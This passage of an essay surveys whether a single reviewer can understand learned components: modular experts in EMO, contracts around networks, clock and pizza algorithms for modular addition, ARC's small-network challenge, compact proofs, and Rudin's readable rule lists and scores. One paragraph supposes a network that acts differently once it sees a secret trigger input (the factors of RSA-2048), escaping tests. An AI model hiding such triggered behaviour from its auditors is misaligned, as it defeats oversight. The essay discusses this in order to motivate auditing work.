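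Each module is also large for a person to review. With 16 equal modules, each has 32 units. If every unit receives 512 inputs, a module has 16,384 weights, more than half as many as the whole digit network. The layers that first process the image and the layer that makes the final choice are not divided into modules.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried something similar in *EMO* with a language model of 14 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, with many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. EMO has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, so about one billion parameters process each token. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the tokens in a document may use experts from all over the model. Wang and colleagues made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts and let different documents use different pools. They did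 not label any topics.

They then removed experts to see how independent the groups were. When they kept only the quarter most relevant to a subject such as mathematics or history, EMO's accuracy on exam questions fell by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about three and fifteen points. With all their experts, the two models performed similarly, though EMO did slightly worse on some tests. For example, it solved 12.0% of school mathematics problems, compared with 13.9% for the ordinary model.

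EMO's experts also specialised in ways that are easier to recognise. In the ordinary model, tokens that used similar experts formed groups such as prepositions and definite articles. EMO's groups had labels such as health, news reporting and US politics, although a language model wrote those labels.

Engineers expect to be able to replace one part of a system without disturbing the rest. Wang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of this, in which they removed 32 experts, trained them further and put them back. The whole model improved, but it did not perform as well as the retrained experts did on their own. The model's parts are evidently less separate than those of a well-designed program.

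Wang and colleagues suggest that this structure could make models easier to audit. If a mathematics question activated experts associated with creative writing, a reviewer would have reason to look more closely. They have not tested the idea, and although it would help her choose which experts to examine, she still wouldn't know what those experts compute. An eighth of EMO still has roughly 1.75 billion parameters, and calculating one token by hand would still take about 63 years. To make the inside of a module readable, researchers would need other methods, such as sparse models, in which most weights are zero.

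### A learned box inside a readable program

A learned component usually sits inside a program that people wrote, which prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs. One person might understand this surrounding program as well as Wirth wanted and rely on a contract for the component, stating which inputs it accepts and what must be true of its outputs. Testers would check the component against the contract without examining its internals. Neither Ingalls nor Wirth proposed this for learned components, but it follows ordinary engineering practice.

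Flint gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. A programmer can use it knowing only that a picture goes in and a label with a probability comes out. Flint still does not consider the network comprehensible, because nobody knows how to divide it into clear subsystems. He thinks tests alone justify trust only in simple things. He notes that the US aviation authority approves a new aircraft based on both tests and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

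The surrounding program can enforce some contracts itself. Suppose the hospital replaces its tree of three questions with a large neural network. One line of ordinary code can rate every patient over 65 as high risk without running the network, so the reviewer can be sure that no such patient gets a low rating, whatever the network has learned.

A program can also check some outputs. Flint imagines a network that sorts whole numbers in a setting where a single error would kill someone. He would not trust it based on tests alone, because there will always be lists longer than any he has tried. But a short program can check that each output list is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. If the check fails, the program can use a hand-written sorting routine instead, so the reviewer needs to understand only the check and the routine. No similar check exists for a network that labels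 pictures of cats, because a program that could tell whether the label was right would already do the network's job.

Where the program can neither enforce nor check a property, tests provide only statistical evidence. Take the hospital's requirement that fewer than one in a hundred low-rated patients die. If the true death rate were exactly one in a hundred, the chance that 299 randomly chosen low-rated patients would all survive is

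0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495.

If all 299 pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million cases, she would need about three million cases without a failure.

Such a result applies only to patients who resemble those in the sample and receive the same treatment. A network that had learned the asthma pattern would pass a test on the old records but become dangerous once doctors relied on its ratings. To prevent this, someone would have to think of specifying in the contract how the hospital treats its patients.

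Filan had similar reasons for wanting to look inside networks. Developers can't simulate every situation a system will meet, partly because the system changes its surroundings and people adapt to it. His extreme example is a system that behaves differently once it receives the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. Testers couldn't try that input because they don't know it. A reviewer who could read the network might at least notice a part that checks for it.

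He also suggested that once developers have a simple account of what a module should do, they could make contracts more reliable by training the module further to fit that account. Shah replied that they might as well use the account itself instead of the module, if it ran fast enough. He doubted that this would work well, because he suspected that any simple account of such a module would leave out something important.

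Understanding the surrounding program may also reveal little about what the box has learned. *An Advent of Thought* (Kaarel, 2025) considers systems that do mathematics with a fixed, understandable structure and learn only the content. Kaarel argues that such a system will either get nowhere or work in ways its makers don't understand, even if they think they do because they know its structure. Kaarel compares this to knowing the starting state and laws of a universe without understanding the life that arises in it.

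In a comment on *An Advent of Thought*, Steven Byrnes objected that a finite and legible learning algorithm can discover all this content by itself, and he believes the human brain has such an algorithm. Kaarel disagreed, but found it less clear whether someone could in principle build an understandable system that proves impressive theorems. Even if Byrnes is right, an auditor has to judge what a particular system has learned.

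A contract helps a reviewer less when the learned component does more of the system's work. If the component only sorts lists or rates patients within fixed limits, the surrounding program determines much of what can happen. If the program merely passes text to a language model and back, a reviewer can understand every line of the program and still have little idea what the system will do.

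## Has any trained network been understood completely?

Researchers who try to explain an entire trained network usually choose a very small one, with a task that can be stated in one sentence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, applies a strict test of full understanding. Its researchers have explained a network with ten parameters by that test and more or less explained one with 32, but not one with 432. Researchers have explained much larger networks by looser tests, although others later found that some of these explanations applied less widely than first thought.

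### Adding on a circle

The best-studied task is addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1, like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. A transformer's attention step combines information from different positions in the input, and a layer of neurons then processes the result. Their main network had one attention step and one layer of 512 neurons. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, more than eight times as many as the digit network.

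The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for all of these pairs but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other pairs right too. This delayed jump, which researchers call "grokking", suggested that the network had found a general method.

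The method treats numbers as angles. For a few whole numbers k, known as frequencies, the network turns the input a into the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, and does the same with b. It then combines them using a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and the matching rule for sines, which gives it the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

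score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. For a wrong answer, the cosines take different values and partly cancel when added. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With the frequencies k = 1, 2 and 3,

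score(1) = cos(2π) + cos(4π) + cos(6π) = 3,

score(2) = cos(12π/7) + cos(24π/7) + cos(36π/7) ≈ 0.6235 − 0.2225 − 0.9010 = −0.5.

The other wrong answers give the same three cosines in a different order, so they also score −0.5. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours, 0 and 2, would score 0.62. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998 with k = 1 alone, and a little noise could make one of them outscore the right answer. Using several frequencies widens the gap. The main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

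Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A weighted version of the score formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. A simple formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons, and accuracy did not change when the researchers replaced those neurons with their formulas. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed the network's performance. Keeping only those five lowered its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, by 70%.

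The explanation also let the researchers track the five frequencies through training. They found that the general method had been forming for thousands of passes while performance on new pairs stayed flat. Performance jumped later, when training cleared away the memorised answers. An auditor who had only tested the network while performance was flat would have concluded that it was learning nothing new.

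This comes close to one person understanding a learned component. Nanda worked out the algorithm from the main network's weights, after Tom Lieberum, one of his four co-authors, noticed surprising repeating patterns inside such networks. The paper says the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models would seem to need automated methods. An auditor could confirm the network's accuracy without this analysis, because a computer can try all 12,769 input pairs in moments.

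### A second algorithm for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many of them used a different algorithm from the one Nanda had found. The paper calls Nanda's the clock algorithm and the new one the pizza algorithm.

Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. A pizza network then takes the midpoint between a and b, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply. The weakness of the pizza is that when a and b are almost opposite each other, their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the lines meet. For each frequency, the score includes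 an extra factor that shrinks in such cases:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Clock and pizza networks can be told apart by whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. With p = 7, for example, both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 give the answer 1. In a clock network, that answer scores 3 for both sums. In a pizza network, it scores 3 for 4 + 4 but only 0.62 + 0.22 + 0.90 ≈ 1.75 for 3 + 5, which is still the highest score because no wrong answer scores above 0.23.

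Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in networks whose attention they had fixed to weight all positions equally. When they reduced one such network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. A reviewer who considered only the clock formula could have taken that for a good but imperfect fit.

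With a single circle, this network was only 32.8% accurate, because it failed on pairs that were nearly opposite each other on the circle. Accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles of different frequencies and to 100% with six, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The network was therefore running several imperfect copies of the algorithm side by side.

Networks designed to rely more on attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those that relied less on it tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Among those that added perfectly, only 34% of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers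 left to analyze in detail later.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, to add 7 and 9 modulo 12, start with their sum, 16, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 4, which is the answer.

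Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors that give useful remainders, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, whose members are close together when one steps around the circle in jumps of a suitable size. Each neuron is active when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset, and together the neurons single out one answer. The researchers found this pattern in networks with up to four layers.

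They also prove that a network whose neurons follow simple waves needs few frequencies. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Six are enough when the modulus is 1,130. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a similar hypothesis, that the different designs compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

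An auditor who wants to know where a particular network is likely to fail needs to know whether it uses the pizza algorithm, because only pizza networks have trouble with opposite pairs. The abstract account might be enough for someone who only wants to know what these networks have in common.

### From sums to shuffles

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set whose elements can be combined in pairs, subject to a few rules, to give another element of the set. The possible shuffles of five cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) described the algorithm for modular addition as "completely understandable" but noted that its waves were specific to that task. They proposed a version for any group, in which the network represents each element as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and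 combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. Adding angles on a circle is a special case of this method.

According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and others later analyzed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different mechanism based on cosets. One coset, for example, is the set of all shuffles that move the top card to third place. A network can identify the resulting shuffle without multiplying any matrices if it can tell which of several such sets the shuffle belongs to. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that all such networks multiply matrices. Because their approximate cosets include ordinary cosets, they conjecture that one account may cover both sums and shuffles, and they leave this for others to test.

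Other attempts to extend the original result also ran into difficulty. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that exact analysis is harder for modular operations other than addition, because some have no known algorithm to look for, so it uses summary measures of the waves instead. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) accepts that the networks use waves for modular addition but says that fully comprehending how they do so "remains challenging", especially in theory.

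### How far to trust a first explanation

The clock explanation of Nanda's main network has held up fairly well, but the assumption that similar networks would work the same way proved false. So an auditor who has explained one version of a component can't reuse her explanation after the builders change its width or its attention step, even if the new version gives the same answers.

The dispute over shuffles should worry the reviewer more, because both accounts are of networks trained on the same task under the same conditions. Researchers can find evidence for whichever structure they expect, whether matrices or cosets. An explanation that fits the network is only weakly supported if a rival would fit nearly as well. A better test is to find a case where the rivals' predictions differ, as those of the clock and the pizza do for 3 + 5 and 4 + 4. But the reviewer has to think of the rival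 before she can run that test.

In both disputes, the original and rival explanations came from different people. Nanda and Chan helped write the first papers on both sums and shuffles, so the proposal about shuffles came partly from people who already had a successful account of sums. This is a reason to have a second reviewer examine the same weights without having read the first one's account, though it does not prove that the earlier success misled Nanda and Chan.

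### Measuring an explanation by the proof it shortens

Replacing parts of a network with formulas, as Nanda and colleagues did, tests how well an explanation holds on average, so it can miss a small unexplained part that matters only on rare inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

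Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. Each is a transformer with a single attention step and no layer of neurons, and its dimensions imply 8,320 parameters. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, it gives a number about 3.44 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the other 47%, so the network should still output 50. The researchers checked that the order of the inputs hardly matters and that the remaining route through the network, which bypasses attention, contributes almost nothing.

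A proof consists of a mathematical argument and a calculation that a computer runs on the network's weights. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. A reviewer could read the argument and rerun the calculation without having to trust whoever explained the network.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which requires no explanation of how it works. A shorter proof relies on the attention step taking a weighted average of what it reads. It requires checking only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 10, 49, 50, 3, this means checking combinations of 50, 3 and 10 and combinations of 50, 3 and 49. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get 10, 49, 50, 3 right.

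Even shorter proofs group many cases together and assume the worst within each group. They give any unexplained part the value that would do the most harm. The table shows three of the 102 proof strategies, with average results for the 151 networks. The last column shows how long the calculation would take at one operation per second.

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy | Time by hand |
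|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 141 trillion | 99.92% | 4.5 million years |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million | 95.3% | 1 year |
| Also group cases and assume the worst | 2²¹ ≈ 2.1 million | 70.2% | 24 days |

Using a little understanding of the network made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using more saved much less work and lowered the guarantee by another 25 points. Without a more careful way of adding up errors, the last proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy, and some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

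The guarantee was higher when the explanation was more accurate. Some proofs use the close approximation that attention depends only on the size of the number. Proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees for networks where this approximation was more accurate.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone who accepted the explanation would still have to fill in by observation. For the shortest proofs, the count was about 4,000 to 8,000, in a network with 8,320 parameters. "Attend to the largest and copy it" is therefore an accurate summary, but it leaves out a great deal. In particular, they never found a short account of how the network does the copying.

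But part of the gap between 70.2% and 99.92% comes from the proof method. Each approximation introduces a small error, and a proof must allow for all the errors adding up in the worst possible way. In the real network the errors mostly don't add up this way, but the researchers could not show why without doing the full calculation. They suspect there is often no short explanation for this that a person could follow. In that case, a reviewer might understand everything in a network that can be understood and still be unable to prove it works. The researchers suggest future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

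### Ten parameters, 32 and 432

ARC is pursuing estimates of that kind. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain trained networks completely. ARC argues that large language models can easily do the same tasks as these networks, so anyone who wants to understand a language model fully must first be able to understand these.

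The family of networks that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update a small memory after each. A network with d memory units and n numbers to read has d + d² + nd parameters. That is 10 parameters for two units and two numbers, 32 for four units and three numbers, and 432 for 16 units and ten numbers.

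ARC defines explaining a network as deducing its accuracy from its weights. The deduction must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones, an assumption every ordinary test has to make. By ARC's standard, the deduction should come at least as close to the true accuracy as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

ARC's standard for full understanding is even stricter. It counts, in bits, every fact in the explanation that was taken from the weights and could have been otherwise, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits that training used to select the network. A case-by-case list of what the network does would usually be too long to qualify.

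The ten-parameter network passes. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC used its explanation of the network to build a perfect version by hand, which shows how the network works. Suppose it receives 3 and then 5. After the 3, its two memory units hold 3 and 0. At the next step, the first unit becomes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2. The second would become 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, but these units replace negative values with zero. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, or 2, and the score for the second position is the reverse, or −2. The network outputs the position with the higher score, which is the first, where the 3 was.

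The trained network follows the same plan with less tidy weights. ARC divided its possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the network cannot make an error. In the other two, it compares the numbers using two weights that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference predicts roughly one error in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. The facts ARC had to check add up to about 40 bits, which it considers a plausible match for the amount of work done in training.

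ARC could not use the same approach unchanged on larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially as a network takes more steps. For the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as random testing. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network but is less sure.

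The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out the role of five of its 16 memory units. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. ARC extended this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those in its own design. It also had no way to handle the small errors in its descriptions, a problem Gross and colleagues had also met. ARC says it would be a major breakthrough to deduce this network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing can measure it.

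Testing is enough to measure average accuracy, since 10,000 random tests would usually give it to within about 0.4 percentage points. ARC is more interested in failures too rare to turn up in any feasible number of tests, which a deduction from the weights could reveal.

### Attempts since then

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One found a formula that explained 99.2% of the variation in the activity of four units, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The reader also listed what was still unexplained, including most of the other units and how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position, which is what the task requires it to find.

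The other reader, Martin Keane, sorted the units into types such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that removing almost any unit badly reduced accuracy. A respondent asked for an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights, without relying on patterns observed in the network's behaviour. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step, which depends on the positions of the two largest numbers. For each of the 90 possible pairs of positions, the rest of the calculation is a different linear formula. Keane was unsure whether this answered the challenge.

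Someone studying a network may also conclude that it has no short explanation. In an older challenge from the researcher Stephen Casper, participants had to recover the secret rule that a small transformer had learned for labelling its inputs. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did not find the rule but made a strong case that finding it was not feasible. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk. Such a result would be awkward for an auditor, because it is informative about the network but does not help her predict what the network will do.

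ARC has made progress on a related problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats random testing for wide networks whose weights are still random. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the method doesn't account for. One ARC researcher, giving a personal view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to problems of identifying such structure and using it to improve the estimates.

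The table brings together the networks that researchers have studied most thoroughly. Reports of working time are scarce, so it lists the people involved.

| Network | Parameters | People | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | about 227,000 | One main researcher, four co-authors | 79 of 512 neurons; about 5% of the variation in scores |
| Largest of four numbers (Gross and colleagues) | 8,320 | Eight authors | How it copies; why small errors don't add up |
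| Smaller of two numbers (ARC) | 10 | Several researchers | Nothing of importance |
| Second-largest of three (ARC) | 32 | Several researchers | Possibly nothing; ARC is unsure |
| Second-largest of ten (ARC) | 432 | Several researchers, then two readers | Most of the 16 units; any deduction of accuracy |

One person could largely explain 227,000 parameters when several people could not explain 432, partly because their aims differed. Nanda and colleagues wanted to identify the algorithm and show that the network relied on it, and did not try to deduce the error rate from the weights. The larger network was also very repetitive. Dozens of its neurons followed the same wave, so one formula described them all, and the unexplained remainder could be removed without harm. In the 432-parameter network, almost every unit seems to matter. A reviewer may therefore find a large network with spare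 capacity easier to explain than a small one with little to spare.

Even if someone meets ARC's challenge, the result may not help a person understand the network. ARC wants an algorithm that produces such estimates for networks of any size, and calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" interpretability. An auditor with such an algorithm could learn how often a component fails without knowing how it works. She would also have to understand the algorithm well enough to trust its estimates.

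## Can a learned component be built so that one person can read it?

Nanda's group and ARC studied networks trained only for accuracy, and then had to work out what those networks did. A builder who expects an audit can instead restrict training to models that a person can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that builders should do this wherever a model's output can seriously affect someone's life.

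### Why Rudin rejects explanations added afterwards

People often explain an opaque model by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates its answers. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that if the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the reader doesn't know which of the simpler model's explanations are wrong. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

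Two models whose outputs closely match may still work differently. US courts use the commercial program COMPAS to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts that correlate with race. If so, an auditor who relied on the linear model would look for an input that doesn't exist, and might overlook the inputs that produce the difference in scores between racial groups.

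COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. But it needs more than 130 facts about each person, which makes it easy to run incorrectly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%.

A model with three inputs would have a mistake on only 3% of its forms.

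### Rules and points that training can choose

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a short list of rules. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
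- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, these rules made errors of each kind about as often as COMPAS did. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. On this data set, the algorithm took less than a minute to find a list and prove that no other had a lower total.

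A reviewer can read the whole component in a minute and question, for example, why it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age, also with no record. Shallow decision trees, such as the hospital's pneumonia tree, can be read in the same way.

Scoring rules use points instead of questions. Doctors, courts and lenders have used them for decades, and panels of experts often chose the points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present an algorithm called RiskSLIM that learns the points from data. Rudin gives an example that predicts a new arrest within three years of someone's release:

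| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests reach a second cut-off | 1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 on release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over on release | −1 |

The total gives the risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 50%. A 30-year-old with no prior arrests scores 0, which gives 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 26.9%, and a 45-year-old scores −1, which gives 11.9%. The highest possible score, 4, gives a risk of 95.3%.

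A reviewer can see from the table alone that the estimated risk of a person with no prior arrests falls by almost half on their 25th birthday. She can also see that the seriousness of the latest crime doesn't affect the estimate. It doesn't affect COMPAS scores either, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. As with the hospital's tree, though, the reviewer would need records of outcomes to check whether the estimates are accurate.

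Finding a good rule of this kind is difficult. RiskSLIM can give each input any whole number of points from −10 to 10, so 20 candidate inputs allow 21²⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ combinations. The results can still be very stable. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) used RiskSLIM on records from Kentucky. For predicting violent and drug offences within two years, the algorithm produced the same rule from each of five overlapping portions of the data. An auditor's reading of such a rule would probably still be correct after retraining, whereas networks that learn addition can switch from one algorithm to another.

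Additive models give each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points. A model of credit risk might compute

total = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments),

and a reviewer can look at each curve as a graph. Because the curves only add up, she can confirm from one graph that more debt never lowers the estimated risk, whatever the other inputs are. She couldn't do this if debt and income interacted inside a network.

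### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate for tabular data with meaningful columns. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports that opaque models performed no better on the contest's data.

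She also gives a reason why accurate, readable models should be common. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a large recent comparison, can't settle the dispute because it covers only models that are meant to be readable. It uses 137 data sets in which a model predicts a number and 79 in which it answers yes or no. For numbers, the best methods were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, and a type of additive model. For yes-or-no questions, no method was consistently best, and the properties of the data did not reliably predict which would do best. Methods that force a model to stay small took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier study as strong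 evidence that readable models need not perform worse, but that study concentrated on additive models.

Their idea of a readable model is also broader than the one-person standard. One of their methods, k-nearest neighbours, answers by finding the most similar cases in the training data. The procedure is easy to understand, but predicting its answers requires knowing the data.

Rohin Shah raised the main objection in his 2020 discussion with Daniel Filan. He agreed that people should use readable models where they work, but thought the successes came from simple tasks with few inputs and wouldn't extend to recognising images or speech. He also doubted that some accurate models must be readable just because there are many of them. He compared this to concluding that the NBA must have short players because it has so many players.

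Shah's example came from *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), where the task was to detect sounds such as "b" and "g" in recorded speech. He said the neural network had an AUC of about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.

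Wu and colleagues used recurrent networks and a method called tree regularisation. During training, they fitted a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no answers and counted how many questions an average case passed through. They then trained the network to minimise

prediction error + λ × average number of questions,

which pushed it towards answers that a small tree could imitate. Training can't adjust weights to shorten a tree directly, because a tiny change in a weight may change the tree abruptly or not at all. A second, small network therefore learned to estimate the length from the weights, and its estimates change smoothly.

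The paper's results partly support Shah's figures. The best ordinary recurrent network scored 0.96, while a network that a tree averaging 23 questions could imitate scored 0.75. With a slightly smaller λ, the tree averaged 28 questions and the network scored 0.90. A decision tree trained directly on the data scored 0.87 but needed 59 questions. The gap Shah describes is real, but allowing five more questions on average would have closed much of it.

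The same paper has results for hospital data, which are closer to Rudin's examples. The table gives AUC scores.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Best recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting "b", "g" and similar sounds | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Predicting death in hospital from sepsis | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Predicting which sepsis patients need a ventilator | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
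| Predicting whether HIV therapy will succeed | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

These results count against Rudin's view, since blood tests and vital signs are meaningful columns in a table. However, the networks could remember earlier measurements. Judging by their number of weights, the logistic regressions saw only the current ones, and the trees probably did too. Rudin would expect a builder to add columns that summarise a patient's history, but Wu and colleagues don't report trying that.

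Even the tree of 28 questions would be hard for a reader to follow. By Friedler and colleagues' count, one pass through it takes 86 operations, close to the 100 at which their participants seemed to struggle. An average speech recording has 614 time steps, and each needs its own pass, so a reviewer would answer about 17,000 questions per recording.

She would also be reading the tree, while the network makes the predictions. The two agreed in 85% of test cases on speech and 81% on deaths in hospital. Rudin's objection to imitations applies fully here. The trees were still useful for finding faults. A sepsis specialist noticed that one tree predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure, which led to ideas about what the data had left out. But a hospital that wanted the reviewer to read the actual model would have to use the tree and accept its lower accuracy. *Optimizing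 for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) later used separate trees for different groups of cases where one tree fitted poorly, which gives the reader several trees to learn.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

A short list of rules can't continue a piece of text, so for language models, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder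 for the network to spread one feature over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed limit when the rest of the network was switched off by freezing each part at its average value. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the network depended on those parts.

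One circuit decides how to close a piece of quoted text. If a program contains print("hello, the next quotation mark must be double, but after print('hello it must be single. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry numbers between them) and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
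2. A later attention step uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text. If the copied number is positive, the model writes a double mark. If it is negative, the model writes a single one.

Gao and colleagues also explained how a model decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket and averages these marks over the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model treats the list as nested and writes two closing brackets.

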